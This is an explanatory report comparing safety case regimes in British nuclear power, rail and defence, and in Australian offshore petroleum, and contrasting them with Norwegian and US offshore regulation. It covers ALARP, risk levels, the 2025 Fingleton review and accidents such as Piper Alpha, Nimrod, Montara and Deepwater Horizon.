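# Safety case regimes in nuclear power, rail, defence and offshore petroleum outside the UK

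## What is a safety case, and how does Britain's nuclear regulator judge one?

A safety case is a documented chain of reasoning, backed by evidence, for the conclusion that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated environment. The organisation that runs the system usually writes the case. Under a safety case regime, that organisation must have a case before work can go ahead, and often a regulator must accept it first. Britain has used such regimes for nuclear power, rail and defence, and Australia uses one for offshore petroleum. Norway and the United States regulate offshore drilling without them. More recently, people drafting rules for artificial intelligence have adopted the idea.

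*Safety cases*, the main guide to the subject that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes for its inspectors, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the operator must show to be true, such as that the fuel in a reactor will hold in its radioactive products during normal running and during any fault that engineers anticipate. The evidence might include tests on the fuel, temperature calculations and operating records from similar reactors. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would explain why fuel that survived those tests will also survive the conditions in this reactor, and on what assumptions. A large plant needs many such claims, so its case is usually a hierarchy of documents, with a summary report at the top and the calculations and records at the bottom.

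### Goals, rules and reasonable practicability

Prescriptive regulation specifies the equipment, design or procedure an operator must use, so an inspector only has to check that the operator has used it. Goal-setting regulation specifies the safety outcome and leaves the method to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk. This suits new reactor designs, for which nobody could have written detailed rules beforehand. It also makes the inspector's job harder, because competent engineers may disagree about whether a design meets the goal. In the safety case, the dutyholder has to argue that its design does.

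British nuclear law contains both kinds. It fixes the limits on radiation dose at 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of dose weighted for likely harm) a year for a worker and 1 mSv a year for a member of the public. But the main duty is a goal. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators more often talk about reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means the same thing.

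The test for ALARP goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board, about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway gave way. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* condenses the test into two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do so? The dutyholder can reject a measure only if the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, not just somewhat greater than the benefit.

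Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent harm with a money value of B. An ordinary cost-benefit test would drop the measure once C exceeded B. Under gross disproportion, the dutyholder may drop it only once C exceeds k × B, where k is greater than one. The law sets no definitive value for k. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, suggested a factor of up to three for workers. For the public, he suggested about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was higher.

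An operator may include the profit it loses while a plant is shut for safety work in the cost of that work. ONR will not accept the argument that an operator cannot afford the work, because it holds every dutyholder to the same standard whatever its resources. It also will not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the whole argument, and most decisions do not get as far as needing one. Inspectors look first to relevant good practice, meaning the controls that normally reduce a risk of that kind to ALARP. They find these in approved codes of practice, published guidance and engineering standards. A dutyholder may do something different if the result is at least as safe.

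### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Britain's nuclear regime began with a fire in October 1957 at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The fire released radioactive iodine, which drifted over the surrounding farmland. Parliament created a licensing system for nuclear sites in 1959 and replaced that law in 1965 with the Nuclear Installations Act, which is still in force. In addition to licensing, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 required nuclear sites, like every other workplace, to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable.

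The safety case became widely known through the offshore oil industry. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator for acceptance and that goals replace many of the detailed rules. The regulations that followed in 1992 became the model that other industries and countries cited.

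### Writing the case and checking it

Nobody may install or operate a reactor in Britain without a site licence from ONR, which carries 36 standard conditions. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to use it to set the limits within which the plant will run. Condition 14 requires proper arrangements for producing safety cases, and condition 15 requires proper arrangements for reviewing them periodically.

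The licensee owns the safety case and remains legally responsible for it even if it pays consultants to do the analysis. ONR expects the licensee to have enough in-house expertise to understand and act on what the consultants write. ONR also wants the people who operate and maintain the plant to help draft the case, so that it describes the plant as it really is.

A safety case develops with the plant. At the early design stage, it is mostly a statement of principles and intentions. Before construction, the licensee should show that the detailed design will meet its safety objectives, and before operation, that the plant as built meets them. Later versions cover removing the fuel and dismantling the site. ONR may set hold points, at which it wants to be confident in the case before the project continues.

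Inspectors sample the licensee's analysis rather than repeat it, choosing what to sample by the size of the hazard, the novelty of the design and the licensee's record. They judge it against the Safety Assessment Principles, which ONR is revising; the current draft is ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). One of the principles is defence in depth, which means having several independent barriers so that the failure of one does not release radioactivity. The principles are guidance for inspectors and in most cases have no legal force. A licensee may depart from them if it can show an equivalent level of safety, and inspectors are to look for an overall balance of safety rather than tick off each principle.

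ONR also lists signs of a poor case. Some authors do not know the plant and describe it as designed, without later modifications or ageing. Some operators write the ALARP argument last, to justify decisions they have already taken. Inspectors also look for unchallenged claims that rest on expert judgement. If they find a case inadequate, ONR has legal powers to withhold permission, order a shutdown or prosecute.

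About every ten years the licensee must reassess the whole safety case. In this periodic safety review it compares the plant with current standards, checks the condition of the equipment, and looks ahead over at least the next ten years of operation. In his October 2026 annual report, the chief nuclear inspector judged the industry safe but included Sizewell B, Britain's newest working power reactor, among the sites with shortcomings because its periodic safety review needed improvement, according to nuclear-news, in *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

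### The two levels of risk

ONR judges risk against two numerical levels. Risk above the basic safety level is unacceptable. Below a second, much lower level, inspectors stop pressing for improvements. The scheme comes from the Sizewell B inquiry of the 1980s. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, asked HSE to publish guidelines on what risks people should have to tolerate from nuclear power. HSE divided risk into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions, and ONR's two levels are the boundaries between them.

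The main figures for accidents in the 2026 draft, per year, are these:

| Measure | Basic safety level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| One person's risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Accidents at a facility that give someone off site more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
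| Accidents at a facility that give someone off site 0.1 to 1 mSv | 1 | 1 in 100 |

To compare a complex plant's risk with these levels, analysts use probabilistic safety analysis. They list the sequences of failures that could lead to a release, estimate how often each would occur (f) and how likely it would be to kill a particular person (p), and add up the products (risk = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + ...). Suppose a plant has two serious sequences, one expected once in 1,000 years with a 1% chance of killing a given worker, and the other expected once in 10,000 years with a 10% chance. Each contributes 1 in 100,000 a year, so the worker's total risk is 2 in 100,000 a year.

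That is a fifth of the basic safety level and twenty times the lower level. The plant is in the tolerable region, but the licensee still has to show that no further reduction is reasonably practicable. Suppose a standby pump would eliminate one of the two sequences, halving the risk for each of 200 workers. Over thirty years the pump would prevent 200 × 1/100,000 × 30 = 0.06 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million (an illustrative figure), the benefit is £120,000. With Locke's factor of three, the licensee would have to fit the pump unless it cost more than about £360,000. A real calculation would also count clean-up and harm outside the site. If comparable plants already had such pumps as a matter of good practice, an inspector would have little need for the calculation.

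Above the basic safety level, an old plant may keep running only if the licensee can show that it has no reasonably practicable way of reducing the risk in the short term. The licensee also needs a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can, and failing that, inspectors should consider a shutdown. Below the lower level, inspectors check that the risk estimate is credible and pursue it no further. The legal duty to reduce risk still applies there, so a cheap and obvious improvement remains compulsory at a risk of one in ten million, even if no inspector will ask for it.

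For accidents that kill 100 people or more, both levels are ten times stricter than those for an individual. The count includes people on and off the site, and both immediate deaths and those that occur decades later. The later deaths matter a great deal because a large release would give small doses to a great many people far away, some of whom would eventually die of cancer.

### The 2025 review

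In 2025 the government asked a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to find out why nuclear projects in Britain cost so much and took so long. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, reported that safety cases had become longer, more technical and harder to use, until readers could no longer pick out the main points from the detail. He blamed dutyholders for adding detail to avoid an argument with the regulator, regulators for seldom telling them to stop, and both for contracting work out to consultancies that had no reason to keep it short. He also reported that several layers of reviewers in the defence programme re-examined the same technical data.

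Fingleton's evidence does not fully support this conclusion. His only indication of volume, tens of thousands of pages for a project, combines safety cases with environmental assessments and planning applications. He gives no figures showing growth over time. To encourage people to speak openly, he also chose not to cite the consultation responses or the material behind his case studies, so outsiders cannot check them.

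The case studies mostly concern a related complaint, excessive caution. When Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for assessment, some inspectors objected to the height at which it would lift spent fuel, citing a 30 cm limit from Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative would have needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable cost and delay. The reactor's designers also added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Another dutyholder rejected modular manufacturing because it thought the regulator would disapprove, though the regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked it.

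Fingleton's argument about the dose figures is stronger, because readers can follow the arithmetic. Regulators assume that harm is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold, and that each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A risk of one in a million a year then corresponds to 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv. That was ONR's lower level for a member of the public during normal operation. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine, and a transatlantic flight adds 0.08 mSv. Fingleton also calls ALARP a ratchet. He found that the regulator had lowered some of its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had barely changed.

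Designers understandably treated the figures as targets, although defenders of the figures answered that they bind nobody and only tell inspectors when to stop. The figures were called "basic safety objectives" at the time, and as late as October 2025 ONR was telling inspectors that new facilities should aim to achieve them where reasonably practicable.

Fingleton recommended shortening safety cases and returning them to their original purpose, as documents that the dutyholder uses to run the plant. He also wanted the government to define tolerable risk and replace the test of gross disproportion with a plain test of proportionality. Lord Mance had already called the phrase "gross disproportion" "an unjustified gloss" on the statute in a Supreme Court judgment.

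In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy*, an October 2026 brief that appeared on nuclear-news, Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the government's programme of nuclear deregulation rests on assumption instead of evidence, plays down safety risks and denies any trade-offs. They suspect a less visible motive, the need to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. Fingleton insists that he does not intend to weaken safety, and expects it to improve as effort moves to where it matters.

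Part of the disagreement is about what would replace a delayed reactor. Fingleton argues that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by displacing gas, so delay also harms people. Stirling and Johnstone object that the government never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If wind or solar power would replace the gas instead, much of the reactor's carbon saving disappears. This dispute doesn't settle whether safety cases are too long, and someone who thinks they are could still distrust the wider programme.

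### The reset

The UK government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised concise safety cases that dutyholders own and understand. Fingleton would have abandoned the legal test of gross disproportion, but ministers proposed to keep the term and define it in legislation.

ONR first revised its own guidance, replacing two older guides with a single one on safety cases in June 2026. It announced the change in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*. Inspectors should now expect a case to avoid needless complexity and leave out matters irrelevant to safety, and they should not insist on any particular notation or layout. An appendix uses the 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft to warn against bad safety cases. Dutyholders must also be open about any use of artificial intelligence in preparing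 a case. It is uncertain how much these changes will shorten the documents, because by Fingleton's account much of the excess came from dutyholders guessing at what inspectors wanted.

The draft principles followed on 27 July. In the consultation document, ONR (2026) renamed the basic safety objective the "regulatory focus level" to make clear that it directs inspectors' attention and is not a target for dutyholders. It kept the accident figures for individual deaths and for 100 or more deaths but relaxed several dose figures. During normal operation, the lower level rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year for a member of the public and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv a year for employees on the site who do not work with radiation. For faults that designers must plan for, the corresponding figures rise from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv off the site and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv on it.

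Under the calculation used to set the old public figure, a dose of 0.1 mSv a year means a risk of death of 5 in a million, five times what HSE called broadly acceptable. That dose is still a tenth of the legal limit. ONR justifies the new figure by the doses it finds around existing sites and modern designs, and by how accurately doses can be measured. It proposes to loosen its dose figures without citing a new estimate of the harm, and the regulator had also tightened them without one in 2006.

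The government asked an independent expert panel to say what risk society should regard as broadly acceptable, and to report by June 2026. It told the panel not to reconsider the legal dose limits or the assumption that harm is proportional to dose. ONR was still waiting for the findings when it opened its consultation in July. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found at the end of September that the risk definitions were more than 90 days late and that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress. The panel appears to have published nothing by early December. ONR has undertaken to issue the final principles by the end of 2026 and to update the risk levels once it has the panel's findings, so the levels in the final version may still change.

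## What happened when rail, defence and Australian offshore petroleum adopted safety cases?

When the British government broke up and privatised the state railway in the 1990s, it gave much of the job of judging safety cases to a company with a financial stake in the railway. A nuclear licensee, by contrast, submits its safety case to a public regulator with no financial stake in the plant.

### Rail

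Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, anyone who controlled track and signalling, ran trains or operated a station had to prepare a safety case. Railtrack, the company that took over the track and signals, needed HSE to accept its case. Train operators then submitted theirs to Railtrack.

Railtrack applied a narrower test than HSE. When HSE assessed a safety case, it had to be "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it". Railtrack had to be satisfied only that a train operator's procedures would let Railtrack meet its own legal duties, so it could accept a case with a weakness that endangered passengers but did not affect those duties. Railtrack also depended on the access charges that operators paid. HSE received a copy of each case Railtrack accepted but did not have to approve it. An operator whose case Railtrack rejected could appeal to the Secretary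 of State.

In other ways the regulations were strict. An operator had to follow the procedures in its accepted case and could face prosecution if it did not. It had a defence if following them would have made people less safe and it had no time to revise the case. It also had to consult its workers' safety representatives when writing the case and review all of it at least every three years.

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express bound for Paddington. The collision killed 31 people and injured more than 350, according to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), today's rail regulator. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into this collision. Railtrack judged other companies' safety arrangements, but Cullen found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack itself to respond to two earlier cases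 of trains passing red signals, The Independent reported. Its managers had not appreciated how much infrastructure faults could contribute to such errors, and several groups in the company dealt with overlapping issues, which caused confusion. Cullen also criticised Thames Trains, which had removed all the emergency hammers from its carriages.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who had investigated the Nimrod crash, describes evidence that Cullen's inquiry also heard about the safety cases themselves. An assistant chief inspector of railways told Cullen that using outside consultants to write the cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what staff did in practice, and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Cullen thought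 safety cases were becoming bureaucratic. He said they need not contain every detail of the risk assessment as long as they told the reader where to find it.

By the time Cullen reported in 2001, the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000 had replaced the 1994 regulations and moved the acceptance of train operators' safety cases from Railtrack to HSE. This change ended Railtrack's conflict of interest, but it could not by itself fix the reliance on consultants or the shallow audits.

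Britain's railway used safety cases only until 2006. A European directive of 2004 required countries to certify railway companies on the basis of a safety management system, a company's documented arrangements for finding, controlling, auditing and reviewing its risks. The directive had a partly commercial aim, since a common approach would make it easier to run trains across borders. Train operators in Britain now needed a safety certificate, and infrastructure managers a safety authorisation. ORR, which took over rail safety from HSE in April 2006, issues these once it has accepted the company's system.

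Much of the old regime survived. A main-line company still needs permission to operate, which ORR can revoke. The Department for Transport called the new requirement similar to the old one in its *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016). The main loss was the safety case's explicit argument, which had to persuade HSE that an operation was safe. An applicant for a certificate instead has to show how its management system allows it to run safely, so ORR spends more of its effort on how the company is organised and less on a claim about the level of risk.

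Network Rail, which had replaced Railtrack, raised a different objection. The 2000 regulations had required train operators to comply with the infrastructure company's safety case, and the new ones did not. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) says that such a requirement would have breached the directive, under which all companies must cooperate as equals in a shared system. Network Rail had a point, because its safety case had been the one document that every operator on its tracks had to follow, and a general duty to cooperate is harder to enforce.

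There is little evidence on how well certificates work. In a 2015 survey for the government's review, 71% of 56 respondents agreed that the regulations were working well, but this was the opinion of people in the regulated industry. An independent evaluation in 2010 found that the regulations had met most of their objectives or were on course to do so. Tramways and other systems that run at no more than 40 km/h need a written management system but no certificate. Britain could have brought back safety cases after Brexit but kept the certificates with minimal changes, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *ROGS*, a guide to the regulations.

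### Defence

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) obtains safety cases largely through its contracts. Its Defence Standard 00-56 binds a supplier once the MOD writes it into the contract. Issue 2, from 1996, set out the analyses a supplier had to perform and required more demanding methods for more critical systems. Issue 3, from December 2004, dropped most of this and required the supplier to argue explicitly that the system was safe, using whatever evidence was appropriate.

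Issue 4 added the now familiar definition of a safety case to the standard in 2007 and required the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Many other industries have borrowed the wording. The Ministry of Defence has revised the standard several times since, including Issue 7 in 2017. Its current procedure for project teams, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), keeps the definition.

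Most of the work on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod, a 1960s reconnaissance aircraft, came before Issue 3. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, drew up the case with the MOD's Nimrod project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The people who flew and serviced the aircraft at RAF Kinloss in Scotland took no part, and very few knew that a safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

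On 2 September 2006, soon after Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air over Afghanistan, leaking fuel touched a hot pipe in the lower fuselage and caught fire. The crew could not reach the compartment where the fire started, and it had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the danger to the original design and later modifications, which put fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees. Crews had reported fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and the RAF had come to treat them as normal. The safety case was the best chance to catch the problem. It listed the problem as hazard H73 but did not include a proper assessment of it.

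Engineers normally close a hazard in such a list once they have shown it is under control. BAE Systems had left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, since H73 was in both. The safety case also ignored the lack of fire suppression in the compartment. It could hardly have counted as a valid case for the aircraft's safety under the later definition in Issue 4.

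Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork, and the hazards left open in it as untidy record-keeping rather than warnings. Someone without special knowledge of the aircraft could have asked why a finished case still had so many open hazards.

The review's thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes the pressure on the ministry's staff. The organisation that supported aircraft in service had a target of cutting its costs by a fifth in about five years. The Nimrod project team had to make its share of the savings while keeping an old fleet flying past its planned retirement, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan added to the demand. In 1998 an internal airworthiness review had warned of a conflict between shrinking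 resources and rising demands, but those who discussed it dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave called these pressures a significant cause of the loss. They help explain why the team gave the safety case so little attention, though a better-funded team with the same assumption might have signed it too.

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. He recommended one short document for each type of aircraft, backed by a single register of risks. The services or their regulator would write the document instead of paying industry to, and crews and mechanics would have a major role. He also wanted the regulator to own the case. That would have solved the problem of outsourcing, but a regulator that owns the case is poorly placed to reject it. ONR, the nuclear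 regulator, insists that the licensee own its case for much the same reason.

In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs that the government would create a military aviation authority and change how it managed airworthiness, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority now regulates defence flying independently of the teams that buy and support the aircraft. Defence Equipment & Support, the MOD's procurement arm, counts the authority among the review's most significant results. The new name for safety cases did not catch on, and the authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still calls them "air system safety cases". The manual's chapter on common pitfalls uses the Nimrod as its example.

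The ministry's 2024 procedure for equipment in general makes an assumption similar to the old one. Project teams must carry out a safety appraisal of equipment already in service without a safety case, but according to the procedure, most of the hazards, and probably all of them, should already have been identified and controlled. The procedure also requires teams to record the hazards in either case and to check existing safety arrangements against accident and defect records. Even so, a team that starts out expecting to find nothing is in the same position as the people who reviewed the Nimrod.

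### Australian offshore petroleum

The MOD lets a project pass a milestone with "caveats" on its safety case, such as temporary limits on how crews use the equipment, provided that managers consider how to publicise and enforce them. Australia's National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) can also accept a safety case with conditions, but its *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) allows this only in exceptional circumstances and with the chief executive's agreement. NOPSEMA treats the need for conditions as a sign of a poor safety case and prefers to reject such cases.

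Australia adopted offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha. The operator of a platform, drilling rig or pipeline writes the case, and commits an offence if it carries out an offshore activity that no accepted case covers. A case has three parts. The facility description sets out what is on the facility and what people do there. The formal safety assessment identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, estimates how likely and how severe each accident would be, and lists the controls that reduce the risk to ALARP. The third part describes the safety management system that keeps those controls working. For a gas leak, the assessment might list detectors and shut-off valves as controls, the facility description would show where they are, and the management system would specify who tests them and how often.

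An operator must also show that its workers took an effective part in developing the case, and that it will keep consulting them so they can form their own view of the risks. The RAF had done neither at Kinloss. NOPSEMA also requires validation for some facilities, in which independent experts confirm that the design and the main safety equipment meet suitable standards. The operator and NOPSEMA agree the scope of the validation before the operator submits a new case, and can sometimes agree that none is needed.

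NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new case and 30 days on a revised one, although it can extend both. It always examines certain points in detail, including the choice of safety-critical controls and workforce involvement. For a new case or a five-yearly revision, it then samples at least three topics, two of them specific major accidents where possible. It normally requests further information at most twice on a new case and once on a revision. Before finally rejecting a case, it gives the operator a chance to correct and resubmit it, usually within 180 days.

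An assessor who examines only a sample of a safety case can miss its flaws. If a case covered ten possible major accidents and its argument about one of them was poor, an assessor who picked two at random would miss the poor one four times out of five. NOPSEMA, like ONR, chooses what to examine by risk, novelty and past record, so the real odds should be better. It also starts by assuming that the operator's information is correct, so an inaccurate but well-written case could pass, and inspectors would have to find the error later, on the facility. The problems in the Nimrod case would have been easier to catch, because its open hazards were visible in the document.

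According to NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), operators must revise an accepted safety case after five years, when circumstances change or the risk rises significantly, and whenever NOPSEMA asks. The five-year revision must explain how the operator will keep its safety equipment working as the facility ages, a subject on which the Nimrod safety case was weak. If NOPSEMA rejects a revision, the existing case stays in force, but NOPSEMA can withdraw its acceptance of that case as well.

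The current rules, the Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024, also involve NOPSEMA before there is a safety case to assess. The developer of a new production facility must send it a design notification describing the main design choices and the reasons for them. NOPSEMA wants this soon after the developer has chosen a concept and before much detailed engineering, while changes are still cheap. It cannot accept the later safety case without the notification.

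For many years the safety case regime covered offshore facilities but not the wells beneath them. On 21 August 2009 oil and gas burst from a well at the Montara platform in the Timor Sea, off north-western Australia. Everyone on board escaped, but the well leaked for more than ten weeks. A government commission of inquiry found that the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well had failed, and that the operator, PTTEP Australasia, had never fitted one of the two pressure caps it had planned as a backup. NOPSEMA's predecessor accepted safety cases for platforms and rigs, but it did not approve the plans for drilling and sealing wells. The Northern Territory's resources department approved those plans on the federal government's behalf, and the commission judged its scrutiny wholly inadequate.

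In 2011 the federal government made the safety regulator responsible for well integrity, and at the start of 2012 it added environmental management and renamed the agency NOPSEMA. The operator still submits a well operations management plan separately from the safety case, but NOPSEMA now assesses both.

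## How do Norway and the United States regulate offshore drilling without safety cases?

An oil company needs the regulator's consent before it starts drilling in Norwegian waters, but it does not have to write a safety case first. The United States considered safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, but instead required every offshore operator to run a safety management system.

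### Norway

Norway moved away from prescriptive regulation after a blowout on the Bravo platform in 1977 and the capsizing in 1980 of the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating hotel for oil workers, which killed 123 of the 212 people on board. Most of its rules now set goals, an approach Norwegians call functional regulation. Guidelines name recognised standards that will normally satisfy the rules. For example, the rules on wells require barriers that keep a well intact for its whole life. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Regulatory Reform* (2012), the guidelines for these rules point to NORSOK D-010, an industry standard that covers well integrity, cementing and tests of blowout preventers (the stacks of valves that close off a well in an emergency). A company that prefers another method must document that the method also meets the rule.

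Each Norwegian company must also have a management system for finding and correcting the company's own breaches, an arrangement known as internal control. The regulator, which was the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) until it became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority in 2024, mainly audits those systems and adds physical checks where it sees the most risk. It works closely with employers and unions on safety policy. Workers also have legal rights. The PSA's *Guidelines regarding the framework regulations* (2022) cover employee participation and the right of a safety delegate, who represents the workforce, to stop dangerous work.

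In Norway, an operator needs the regulator's consent before it drills or brings a new facility into use, and the regulator can withhold consent if it doubts the company's expertise. Mobile rigs, which move between operators and countries, also need an acknowledgement of compliance. According to the Norwegian Shipowners' Association's *Handbook for Acknowledgement of Compliance (AoC)* (2024), Norway introduced this document in 2000 and made it compulsory in 2004 for mobile units on a national ship register, except storage ships and units that the field operator runs itself. The applicant, usually the rig's owner, compares the rig and its management system with the current Norwegian rules, deals with any gaps, then applies. The regulator issues the acknowledgement to express its confidence that the rig can work within the rules.

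An application for an acknowledgement has to show that the rig complies with the rules, some of which are detailed shipping standards for the hull and marine systems, whereas a safety case would have to argue that the rig's own major accident risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Norwegian companies must still analyse and reduce their risks, but nobody has to combine the analyses into a single argument for the regulator to accept. The acknowledgement has no expiry date, but its holder must keep the application documents up to date and report major changes. Australia, by contrast, requires a revised safety case every five years.

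This system depends on companies telling the regulator the truth and fixing the problems it finds. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) examined the PSA's supervision, mainly its work from 2013 to 2017, and concluded that in the cases it studied the PSA had little effect on how companies managed safety.

At Goliat, a production platform run by the Italian company Eni, the PSA found the same serious faults year after year, including poor control of anything that could ignite leaking gas. In January 2016 it consented to start-up on condition that Eni finish certain work, but did not check that Eni had done so. Nor did it ask for a report by Equinor, Eni's partner in the field, that showed how much remained unfinished. Eni claimed to have corrected breaches that it had not corrected. The PSA halted production only in autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical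 system.

Equinor, which runs over 70% of Norway's petroleum activity, had five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016, the last on the drilling rig Songa Endurance. The incidents shared many underlying causes, although the PSA had ordered the company to address them. The PSA also knew about recurring gas leaks and a maintenance backlog at Mongstad, an onshore plant, but its 2016 audit examined the management system and not the state of the plant. A serious gas leak followed later that year. During the whole period the PSA suspended operations once and never imposed a fine.

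The responsible minister, Anniken Hauglie, replied that these were unusually demanding projects and did not represent the PSA's work as a whole. The auditors had picked troubled facilities, so the audit does not show how often supervision failed. But the PSA had watched these facilities more closely than most, which makes the failures harder to excuse. The auditors found that the PSA generally handled incidents and workers' warnings well.

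Hauglie defended supervision based on trust, but accepted that the PSA might need to use its sanctions more clearly and check that companies had obeyed its orders. She also commissioned a review of Goliat and other construction projects. A safety case might not have helped much at Goliat. The PSA could already have withheld consent, but gave it because it believed what Eni told it.

### The United States after Deepwater Horizon

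On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it. A pressure test that day clearly showed a leak, but BP's supervisors misread the result and the crew carried on preparing to leave the well.

The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, relied mainly on prescriptive rules, and none required an official to look at the test. It had about one inspector for every 54 facilities in the Gulf, compared with one for every five in the Pacific. The government later broke up the agency and in 2011 gave its safety work to the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

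President Obama appointed a seven-member National Commission, which published a unanimous report on 11 January 2011, as its co-chair Bob Graham told a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *National Commission Report on the BP Oil Spill* (2011). The Commission wanted prescriptive rules at least as strict as those of other oil-producing countries. It also wanted to supplement them with a risk-based approach specific to each facility, "similar to the 'safety case' approach" in the North Sea. Operators would have to justify their plans with a safety case, starting with rigs in at least 5,000 feet of water, according to the summary in the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023). (The National Academies advise the US government on science and engineering.)

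The Commission reasoned that fixed rules and checklist inspections responded to the last accident and could not keep up as companies drilled in ever deeper water. It also thought this approach encouraged companies to believe that complying made them safe, which left the regulator responsible for thinking about the risk.

### The SEMS rule

In October 2010 the US government issued the Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule, which made a voluntary industry standard, the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 75, compulsory. Operators had to comply from November 2011. A revision in 2013 added four more elements.

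| Element | What the operator must do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions | Set goals, assign responsibilities and review the programme | 2010 |
| Safety and environmental information | Keep design and process data for the facility | 2010 |
| Hazards analysis | Assess the hazards of the facility and of individual jobs | 2010 |
| Management of change | Assess changes to equipment, procedures or staff before making them | 2010 |
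| Operating procedures | Write down how to run the facility | 2010 |
| Safe work practices | Control dangerous tasks and vet contractors | 2010 |
| Training | Train workers for their jobs | 2010 |
| Mechanical integrity | Test and maintain critical equipment | 2010 |
| Pre-startup review | Check new or heavily modified facilities before use | 2010 |
| Emergency response | Prepare and practise emergency plans | 2010 |
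| Incident investigation | Find the causes of accidents and serious near misses | 2010 |
| Auditing | Have the programme audited regularly | 2010 |
| Records | Document the programme | 2010 |
| Stop-work authority | Let anyone who sees imminent danger stop the job | 2013 |
| Ultimate work authority | Make clear who has the final say on safety at any moment | 2013 |
| Employee participation | Involve workers in developing the programme | 2013 |
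| Reporting unsafe conditions | Tell workers how to report hazards | 2013 |

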